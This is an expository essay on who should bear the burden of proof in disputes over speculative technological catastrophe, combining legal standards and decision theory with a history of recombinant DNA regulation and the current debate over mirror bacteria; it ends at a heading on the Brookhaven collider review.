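# Who bears the burden of proof in disputes over speculative technological catastrophe

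## What a burden of proof is, and what changes when the harm would be catastrophic

A burden of proof is a rule that determines which side loses a dispute if the evidence does not settle it. Courts have used such rules for centuries, mostly to decide questions about past events, such as whether a man stole money or whether a miner's illness came from the mine. Since the 1970s, a harder version has come up repeatedly in science and technology policy. One side, the proponent, wants to run an experiment or build a machine. The other, the objector, warns that it could cause a kind of catastrophe nobody has ever observed, and the evidence remains inconclusive. Biologists have had this dispute over recombinant DNA (genes from one organism spliced into another) and over gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. Physicists have had it over particle colliders,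 and climate scientists over geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The dispute about how soon very capable artificial intelligence will arrive, and how dangerous it will be, follows the same pattern.

### The parts of a burden

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor traced the confusion through the nineteenth century and distinguished the two. The burden of production is the duty to present enough of a case for anyone to examine the matter. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker once that examination begins, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

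The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, one of the claimants in that litigation, had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and sought benefits for black lung disease. The administrative judge found the evidence on both sides equally strong and awarded the benefits, because the Department of Labor followed a "true doubt" rule under which claimants won when the evidence balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because a 1946 statute put the burden of persuasion on the party seeking the award, so a claimant with the same medical evidence would now lose.

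The third component is the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. The fourth is the default, which is what happens while the burden remains unmet. In a criminal trial the accused goes free, and in a civil trial the plaintiff gets nothing. In a dispute over a technology, the default may be to proceed, to wait, or to proceed under limits. It can matter more than the other three components, because scientific uncertainty can last for decades and waiting that long is not very different from a ban.

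The burden of production also matters more than it seems to. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* points out that a court does not search for facts itself but relies on what the parties bring. A regulator or scientific committee can commission its own studies, so an objector with little evidence does not have to lose immediately. But objectors must still produce some minimum of evidence, because otherwise anyone could halt any project by inventing a disaster.

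### Why civil and criminal trials differ

In 1967 a New York family court judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but New York law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that guilt was more likely than not. The boy was sent to a training school for 18 months, which could be extended to as long as six years. The Supreme Court reversed the finding in *In re Winship* (1970), in an opinion by Justice Brennan.

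Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with Brennan, reasoning that a judge or jury can only form a belief about what probably happened and so will sometimes be wrong. A stricter standard makes one kind of mistake less common and the other more common. The choice of standard should therefore "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility of each". In a civil suit over money, a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff is about as bad as one for the defendant, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go.

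*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) turns Harlan's remark into a probability threshold for conviction by comparing the expected loss from each verdict. Suppose correct verdicts cause no loss, a false conviction causes a loss of a, and a false acquittal causes a loss of b. If the probability of guilt is g, the expected loss is (1 − g) × a from convicting and g × b from acquitting. Convicting is the better choice when g exceeds a / (a + b). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half, which is the civil standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a is accordingly ten times b, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

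The same formula can also produce a very low threshold. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) applies it to people whom the state wants to detain for what they might do. If detention lasts three days and would prevent a killing, a missed danger might be ten times worse than a needless detention, and the threshold drops to 9%. The threshold could be 91% if detention lasts two years and would prevent only a fairly minor assault, because a needless detention could then be ten times worse than a missed danger. These figures are less certain than they look, because the threshold also depends on how much value is given to correct verdicts. Jellema notes that, for this reason, proposals sharing Blackstone's ratio have put the criminal threshold anywhere from 55% to 95%.

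### The threshold for a hazardous activity

For a technology the simplest version has two options. Restricting it costs C for certain: the lost time, the abandoned research, the benefits nobody receives. Proceeding costs nothing extra unless the catastrophe happens, in which case it costs H. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected cost of proceeding is p × H, and restricting is better when

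p × H > C, or equivalently when p > p* = C / H.

This is the trial formula applied to different errors. Restricting a harmless activity wastes C. Failing to restrict a dangerous one loses H instead of C, a difference of H − C. Substituting C for a and H − C for b in a / (a + b) gives C / H.

American negligence law has used the same inequality since *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947). The barge Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is liable for failing to take a precaution when the burden of taking it, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, times the injury, L.

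Two examples with invented numbers show how much the threshold can vary. Suppose a chemical plant wants to try a new process. Forbidding it would cost $1 million and an explosion would cost $20 million, so p* is 5%. A manager who thinks the chance of an explosion is 1% should go ahead. Now suppose that forbidding a virus experiment would cost $1 billion, and the worst outcome is a pandemic that kills ten million people. At $10 million per life, H is $100 trillion and p* is 1 in 100,000. An objector who is 99.9% sure that nothing will go wrong still has a strong enough case to forbid the experiment, because the remaining 0.1% is a hundred times the threshold.

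The formula assumes that restriction removes the danger entirely. If restriction removes only half the risk because a rival laboratory would do the work anyway, p* doubles. The formula also assumes that benefits and harms can be measured on one scale of value and that H is finite. If H is infinite, p* falls to zero, and any warning would justify restriction however large the benefit.

### When the burden decides the outcome

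A burden of proof matters only when the two parties' probabilities fall on opposite sides of p*, which is 1 in 100,000 for the virus experiment. Suppose the proponent puts the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 10 million and the objector puts it at 1 in 1,000. The first figure favours going ahead and the second favours restriction, so the decision depends on who bears the burden if the evidence can't settle which is right. If they instead say 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10, their figures still differ by a factor of 500, but both are above p*, so both parties should accept restriction whoever bears the burden. Likewise, if they say 1 in a billion and 1 in a million, both should accept the experiment.

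The parties may also agree about p but disagree about the threshold, p*. A proponent who expects the experiment to yield a vaccine for millions of people assigns a much larger C, and therefore a higher p*.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay prompted by the argument over AI, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recalls a case in which estimates of the risk were far apart. The Space Shuttle Challenger exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the contractor Thiokol argued for hours that the seals on the booster rockets could fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials pushed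 back, one of them asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and the managers overruled their engineers. If the highest acceptable risk lay anywhere between the two estimates, the decision depended on who bore the burden of proof, and that night the burden in effect fell on those who wanted to wait.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting is a separate option from restricting permanently. Let D be the cost of holding off during a study, and suppose for the moment that the study would reveal for certain whether the activity is dangerous. With probability p, the study shows that it is, and society restricts the activity at a cost of C. Otherwise the activity goes ahead at no further cost. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of D + p × C and is worthwhile if that is less than the expected cost of the better immediate choice.

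When p is above p*, restricting is the better immediate choice, and waiting is worthwhile if D is less than (1 − p) × C. When p is below p*, proceeding is the better immediate choice, and waiting is worthwhile if D is less than p × (H − C). For the virus experiment with p at 1 in 50,000, a conclusive study is worth almost the full $1 billion, because it would very probably show that the experiment can go ahead safely. With p at 1 in 10 million, the study is worth at most about $10 million. Its value is highest when p equals p*, where an immediate decision is hardest.

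Real studies are rarely conclusive, and an inconclusive study can help the decision only if at least one of its possible results would move p across the threshold. Ten years of work that could at best lower an estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would not change the decision about the virus experiment. The evidence also has to come from somewhere other than the dangerous act itself, and the activity has to stop in the meantime. A moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt until some condition is met, makes most sense when the condition is a finding that could change the decision.

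Objectors often add, correctly, that a restriction can be lifted later while a catastrophe cannot be undone. The calculations above already account for this because they include the option of resuming the activity after a clean result. But delay also causes irreversible harm if people die waiting for a treatment.

### The weak and strong precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

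The text is narrower than its reputation suggests. It rules out only one argument for delay, that the evidence is uncertain. It assigns no one the burden of proof, and the word "cost-effective" means that the cost of prevention, C, still matters. Anyone who accepts p* = C / H should have no objection to the text, because full certainty would mean p = 1, and p* is below 1 whenever the harm exceeds the cost of preventing it.

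The strong version dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". They reasoned that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that when damage follows, the victims have the difficult task of proving what caused it.

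Besides moving the burden, Wingspread drops two of Rio's limits. The threatened harm no longer has to be serious or irreversible, and the precautions no longer have to be cost-effective, although the statement does call for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action. It also sets no standard of proof. The announcement says that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", but not how firmly. If they must show that p is below p*, the strong principle is a demanding but usable rule. If they must show that p is zero, no activity would pass the test, and the precautions themselves might also fail it. This is roughly the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint, as summarized by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas.

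### Inductive risk

According to the argument from inductive risk, scientists can't simply supply p and leave judges and politicians to weigh the consequences. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In the passage that *Inductive Risk* quotes, he says that this depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". We should want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought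 that probability high enough.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher, has brought the argument into the present debate. In a passage Price quotes, she compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors admit many patients with harmless chest pain to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas wants scientists to weigh the consequences of their own errors in the same way.

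The standard reply is that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can just report a probability, such as 1 in a million. Rudner anticipated this and answered that someone must still decide whether that probability is well enough supported to announce. The dispute continues, though *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, the group that matters most here. When an expert panel announces that an experiment is "safe", it has at least applied some threshold, and unless the panel states it, outsiders can't tell whether it was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million.

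### Where ordinary rules run out

Hand could reason about the risk of the Anna C breaking loose because vessels do break from their moorings, and people who work in a harbour know roughly when this is likely. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and trials cannot supply one. To be 95% confident that a process fails less than 5% of the time, an engineer needs about 60 trials without a failure. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 times, the engineer needs about 300,000, and any failure among them would be the catastrophe itself. Smaller-scale trials help only if the danger does not depend on scale.

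Courts face a similar problem when they have to predict what a person will do. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Warren Burger considered how strongly a state must prove that someone is mentally ill and dangerous before confining him indefinitely in a hospital. Burger doubted that a state could ever prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, and settled on a middle standard between the civil and the criminal one. Nobody can prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an unprecedented disaster will happen either, and often nobody can prove that it will not, so under that standard the side that bears the burden loses. Burger's other reason applies only in part. He thought that continuing review by doctors, and the concern of family and friends, would give a mistaken confinement many chances to be corrected. A mistaken restriction on research can be reviewed in the same way, but there may be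 no such chance after research is mistakenly permitted.

Some scholars of preventive detention would set two standards, one for the probability of harm and another for confidence in that probability. In a calculation Jellema describes for one risk-assessment method, a court needed a predicted chance of at least 65% to be 90% confident that an offender's chance of reoffending was above 50%. The margin came from data on past offenders. New technologies usually lack comparable data, so a claim that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 has no measured margin of error.

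Ordinary negligence law relies heavily on compensation, which also fails here. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, however much damage it does. If restraint would cost it $1 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to hold back only when p is above 10%, while the threshold for everyone else in the virus example was 1 in 100,000. And after a large enough disaster there might be no court to sue in. The burden of proof therefore has to be applied before the activity starts.

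The people who understand a new technology best are often the ones who want to build it. Courts partly address this problem by being reluctant to make a party prove facts that only its opponent knows. That is a good reason to give the burden of production to proponents, who hold the designs and test results, but it does less to settle who should carry the burden of persuasion. Outside reviewers have less at stake, but they depend on the builders for data and sometimes for the theory needed to interpret it. Insiders don't always support the project, either; at Thiokol, the warning came from the engineers who had designed the part.

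## Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to relaxed rules

With recombinant DNA, too, the first warnings came from researchers in the field. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop on Long Island, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack did not want genes from such a virus in anything that could grow in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether SV40 could cause cancer in people. Several million had received polio vaccine contaminated with it with no recorded change in cancer rates, but the records were limited. Berg postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

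By 1973 the worry had spread well beyond one virus. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had used an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which let them join pieces from different sources. Boyer described the work at a conference that June, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of the study.

### The 1974 letter

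*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, asked only for care in putting other animal DNA into bacteria and proposed no limits on the rest of the field.

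They could explain how harm might occur but had almost no data. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new gene might spread widely. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". That was enough to meet a burden of production but would not have met any ordinary burden of persuasion. The letter nevertheless changed the default for the deferred experiments from proceeding to waiting, so inconclusive evidence now counted against whoever wanted to go ahead.

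The moratorium was to last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition turned out to matter more. It let a proponent meet the burden of proof by showing that the organisms would stay contained, without learning whether they were dangerous. The signatories set no standard of proof. They asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

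Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed it. The request was narrow, a meeting to reconsider it was only months away, and the people making it were giving up experiments of their own.

### Asilomar and graded containment

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Watson now wanted the moratorium to end without categorical restrictions, and Maxine Singer of NIH asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, thought experiments with animal viruses should wait for safer vectors, the pieces of DNA that carry a gene into its host. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed that even work confined to bacterial DNA could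 proceed "with absolutely no hazard". Nobody could promise that, so the moratorium would never end if proponents had to prove zero risk.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records the conference's solution, which was to sort experiments by conjectured hazard and match each class with physical and biological barriers. The biological barriers included host bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

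| Class | Conjectured hazard | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Possible to assess, and probably slight | Ordinary practice of a clinical laboratory |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but probably no more harmful than its parent | Restricted access, cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of a new pathogen or of ecological disruption | Rooms at negative air pressure, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
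| High | Potentially severe harm to workers or the public | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust and waste, rigorously tested hosts |
| Deferred | Too serious for any barrier then available | None adequate, so the experiment waits |

The deferred experiments included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of an organism able to make a harmful product.

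Under a yes-or-no burden, a proponent who cannot show that an experiment is safe may not do it. At Asilomar the burden became a sliding one, so the less harmful an experiment looked, the less its proponent had to do before starting. The probability of catastrophe is p = h × e, where e is the chance that an organism escapes and establishes itself, and h is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The sliding burden was attractive because nobody in 1975 could measure h, but bacteriologists and engineers could reduce e and partly measure it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest acceptable p is 1 in 100,000 and that nobody can rule out an h of 1 in 100. The barriers then have to keep e below 1 in 1,000. If h might be 1 in 10, the limit for e falls to 1 in 10,000.

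The weak point is the sorting, which depends on guesses about h. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They put DNA from mammals and birds in a higher class than DNA from cold-blooded animals because they thought it was more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people. This reasoning was sensible, but no experiment had tested it. Given this uncertainty, they chose to start strict and revise the classes upward or downward as knowledge improved.

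Most of the people making the decision at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, and Berg had chosen the guest list himself. An open letter from the group Science for the People, whose signers included bacterial geneticists, urged the meeting to prolong the moratorium until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained what liability a laboratory might face if its organisms escaped. The historian Luis Campos, interviewed in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), says the meeting did not start establishing guidelines until lawyers raised liability. But Fredrickson describes working groups that had been drafting since November, so fear of the courts probably hastened an agreement that was already taking shape. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly, by show of hands,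 to resume work with appropriate safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the statement as a whole, and Cohen's complaint was that he had not seen its wording.

### The NIH guidelines of 1976

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules on 28 February 1975, the day after the meeting ended, and spent the following year developing it into more detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in the summer of 1975, held a public hearing on the committee's draft and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

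The scheme had four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and more of one kind could partly make up for less of the other. To clone DNA from primates, for example, a researcher could use either the most secure type of laboratory with a weakened host, or a less secure laboratory with a host whose weakness had been confirmed by tests on animals and people. NIH barred six kinds of experiment outright, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

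NIH set a numerical standard of proof for biological containment. At the middle level, no more than one host cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going outside laboratory conditions, and the proponent had to supply the data. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed most of two years to produce a strain that NIH would certify. The limit applied to the fraction of cells, not to the probability of disaster. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so if all of it escaped, 10,000 survivors would still satisfy the standard. There was no figure for the overall risk. Fredrickson wrote in an NIH account that the provisions protected workers and the environment "with a wide margin of safety", but he did not quantify the margin.

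The guidelines covered NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). NIH expected other laboratories to follow them, but a company that paid for its own research had no duty to. Some companies still felt bound. Fornell (1977) wrote in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* that industrial researchers applauded the safety provisions but could not do experiments with *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce most antibiotics. The guidelines permitted this work under limits, but the limits amounted to a ban because they required maximum-containment facilities that did not exist and a certified safe host that nobody had developed.

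### Chargaff, Sinsheimer and the Cambridge review

Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, thought the arrangement improper. In 1975 he wrote in the magazine *The Sciences* that at Asilomar "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". In a letter to the journal *Science* the next year, he objected to using *E. coli* because it lives in people, and warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life". He wanted a body representing the public to license research on other hosts.

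Robert Sinsheimer, a Caltech biologist who had been among the more cautious participants at Asilomar, worried instead about mixing the genes of bacteria with those of higher organisms. He suspected that evolution had kept them largely apart and that nobody could foresee the consequences of combining them, so he wanted to confine the work to a few maximum-containment laboratories. In 1977 Cohen and a colleague, Shing Chang, reported that living bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own, which proponents took as evidence that such mixing had always occurred in nature. The experiment showed that this was possible under laboratory conditions, but not how often it happens in the wild. It is also hard to say what finding would have satisfied Sinsheimer, and a burden of proof that no evidence can meet works as a permanent ban.

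Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory at the second-highest level of containment, put Chargaff's complaint about the judge to a practical test. The city council held a hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines, and in July 1976 it imposed a moratorium on work at the two highest levels. It then appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board heard scientists on both sides for about a hundred hours and staged a mock trial.

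In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some extra local precautions and a city committee to oversee them. The council made this law in February, for companies as well as universities. The board had put the burden of persuasion on the researchers. It wrote that knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The lay panel ended up so close to the Asilomar scheme that its recommendation is some evidence against the suspicion that only self-interest had produced that scheme. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the residents had to get their science from scientists, including those who wanted the laboratory.

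### The evidence from Falmouth and the polyoma experiments

In June 1977 about fifty scientists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether inserted DNA could turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. K-12, the standard laboratory strain, descends from a sample that a Stanford hospital patient gave in the 1920s. Unlike most of the Asilomar participants, many of those at Falmouth were specialists in gut infections. They reasoned that to cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive the stomach, settle in the gut, do damage there and pass to the next person. K-12 had lost several of these abilities after decades in the laboratory, and a fragment of foreign DNA was very unlikely to restore them together. Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, who chaired the meeting, told Fredrickson that the participants agreed unanimously that inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

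Other tests supported the same conclusion. One group tried to colonise rats and mice with Curtiss's weakened strain. The animals had no gut bacteria of their own to compete with it, but the group could recover none of the strain over the following two months.

But Gorbach's conclusion was narrower than the fear in the 1974 letter. A bacterium that doesn't start an epidemic could still harm the person who handles it. K-12 might also pass its new genes to hardier gut bacteria before dying. Some participants wrote to NIH afterwards that the meeting had reached no agreement on that point. In later tests by Stuart Levy, also of Tufts, supposedly disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than researchers had predicted.

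NIH also commissioned an experiment on the dispute's original fear, a tumour virus inside a gut bacterium. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, led it in a maximum-containment laboratory in Maryland. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a very small amount can be detected, and tested whether bacteria carrying its complete DNA could infect a mouse. Mice that were fed or injected with these bacteria did not become infected. Some mice did become infected after injections of a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA, but far less readily than with polyoma itself.

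Rowe and Martin's group published these results in *Science* in March 1979, and supporters of relaxation concluded that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria made it less dangerous. That December, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disputed this interpretation in *Nature*. Whether the results were reassuring depends partly on the comparison. The recombinant material was much less infectious than the virus itself, but the few positive results showed that viral DNA could sometimes infect an animal by this new route. The experiment could not provide evidence about genes that do their harm inside the bacterium, by making a toxin or a hormone, and it tested only one virus in one species.

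Meanwhile, in 1977, biologists discovered that the genes of higher organisms usually contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so an unmodified piece of animal DNA rarely yields a working protein in *E. coli*. This meant that cloning random fragments, which scientists at Asilomar had been particularly wary of, was less risky than expected. The interruptions gave no protection when researchers deliberately supplied an uninterrupted gene, as they soon did to make human insulin.

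### Why the rules were relaxed

NIH's first substantial relaxation took effect in January 1979 and greatly eased containment for K-12. It reflected what the National Library of Medicine's note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* calls "a growing realization" that such experiments lacked the hazards scientists had feared. A year later NIH moved most K-12 work to the lowest level of containment. In 1982 it replaced the outright prohibitions with case-by-case review, after rejecting a proposal from David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the guidelines voluntary. By then most experiments could proceed by default, and anyone who wanted a restriction had to make the case for it. Experiments with dangerous pathogens stayed under closer control and were later disputed separately.

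Berg thought that the evidence had led to the relaxed rules. By late 1977 he had concluded that it did not support his original fear, and he opposed the bills then before Congress to regulate the research. Scientists who agreed with him also pointed to more than 250 studies that had caused no apparent harm. But even if any harm would have been noticed, 250 harmless studies establish with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 80 such studies would cause harm. The biology of K-12 supported Berg's case more strongly.

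The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the rules were relaxed mainly because of political and commercial pressure. In her account, leading biologists wanted to head off legislation, and they narrowed the debate from a broad set of hazards to epidemics, the one question on which they could report unanimity. NIH, which both promoted and regulated the research, adopted this narrower focus. Genetic engineering companies were multiplying, and American scientists feared losing ground to European laboratories with looser rules.

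The chronology supports each explanation in part. NIH relaxed the rules first for K-12, the host it knew most about, as expected if evidence was the cause. But the January 1979 revision came two months before the polyoma papers, so their publication cannot have prompted it. And when the committee voted for the wider K-12 exemption that September, researchers had still not tested gene transfer to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population, nor answered several other questions from Falmouth. The evidence on epidemics was good enough to justify some relaxation, but pressure better explains why NIH did not wait for the remaining answers. K-12 has since become a routine tool with no known epidemic from it, which suggests that those who favored relaxation were right about the hazard, though it doesn't show that they had proved it by 1979.

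### *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*

Containment cannot limit exposure when the purpose of an experiment is to release the organism. Release makes e large in p = h × e, so the decision depends on h, which graded containment had allowed everyone to leave unmeasured.

In 1983 NIH approved a field test by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California. They had removed a gene from a bacterium that helps frost form on leaves, and they wanted to spray the altered bacteria on potato plants. The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and a district judge stopped the test. He also barred NIH from approving any other releases.

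In 1985 the federal appeals court in Washington, in an opinion by Judge J. Skelly Wright, upheld the injunction against the California test but lifted the wider ban. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to examine the environmental consequences of their decisions beforehand, and NIH had dealt with the possible spread of the bacteria in little more than a sentence. The foundation therefore won without proving any harm, and the court did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. NIH had failed to meet a burden of production, and the test had to wait until it did. Nobody had to show that the test was safe to any particular standard. After further review, the field tests went ahead in 1987.

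### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use one form of each almost exclusively, with left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists identified the idea as promising for the US National Science Foundation in 2019, and the agency made two grants for related work that year. By 2024 many of the scientists involved had come to oppose it.

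Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the grants, was among nearly forty experts who described the danger in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. Immune systems detect invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack or digest it. The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* reports the experts' rule that research to develop mirror life should stop unless "compelling evidence" emerges that mirror bacteria pose no unacceptable risks.

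This puts the burden of persuasion on the proponent, with waiting as the default and no expiry date. It also abandons the Asilomar bargain, because the *Science* paper opposes creating mirror organisms even with engineered biological barriers. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology), a former mirror-life researcher explains that the group could not imagine a definite way to make mirror organisms safe. If one escaped cell could multiply unchecked, no plausible reduction in e would be enough.

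"Compelling" sets no numerical threshold, but at least some of the evidence seems obtainable without building the organism. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 review of mirror bacteria, advises against direct experiments but describes indirect ones that exploit symmetry. An ordinary bacterium among mirror-image nutrients faces the same problem as a mirror bacterium among ordinary ones, so its growth would indicate whether a mirror bacterium could feed itself in the wild. Researchers can also expose immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

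Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Ratmir Derda and colleagues wrote in *Science* that bacteria also carry complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform, so the immune system might have something to recognise.

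Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, objects mainly to the timing of a halt to this research. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, reports that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has worked since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, and is still years from success. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu proposes making that achievement a checkpoint, arguing that governments would still have time afterward to regulate the mirror version. He compares an early halt to banning molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. But biologists did defer some cloning experiments in 1974, and bacteria were making human insulin four years later, which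 weakens his comparison.

The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist in February 2026, reported that Zhu also supports preventing the creation of dangerous organisms, and that the scientists who issued the warning know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria. Banning the organism would therefore disrupt little current research. The practical dispute is over the mirror ribosome. Adamala would draw the line there, because she thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a living cell would be fairly short. Zhu thinks the gap is very large, and that the ribosome could greatly speed up the discovery of drugs that last longer in the body. His checkpoint could come too late if the path is as short as Adamala thinks, but if he is right about the gap, stopping at the ribosome would give up medical benefits for almost no added safety.

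*Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that the organism is at least a decade away and calls for international "red lines" before then. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of ten to 30 years. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not fund work that leads to one. These measures rely on voluntary restraint, as the 1974 letter did, but they have to hold for much longer and in more countries. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* proposes that the United States seek agreement first with other scientific powers, especially China, because the materials and skills are already available around the world.

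## The Brookhaven collider review, 1999–2000: how small a risk is small enough

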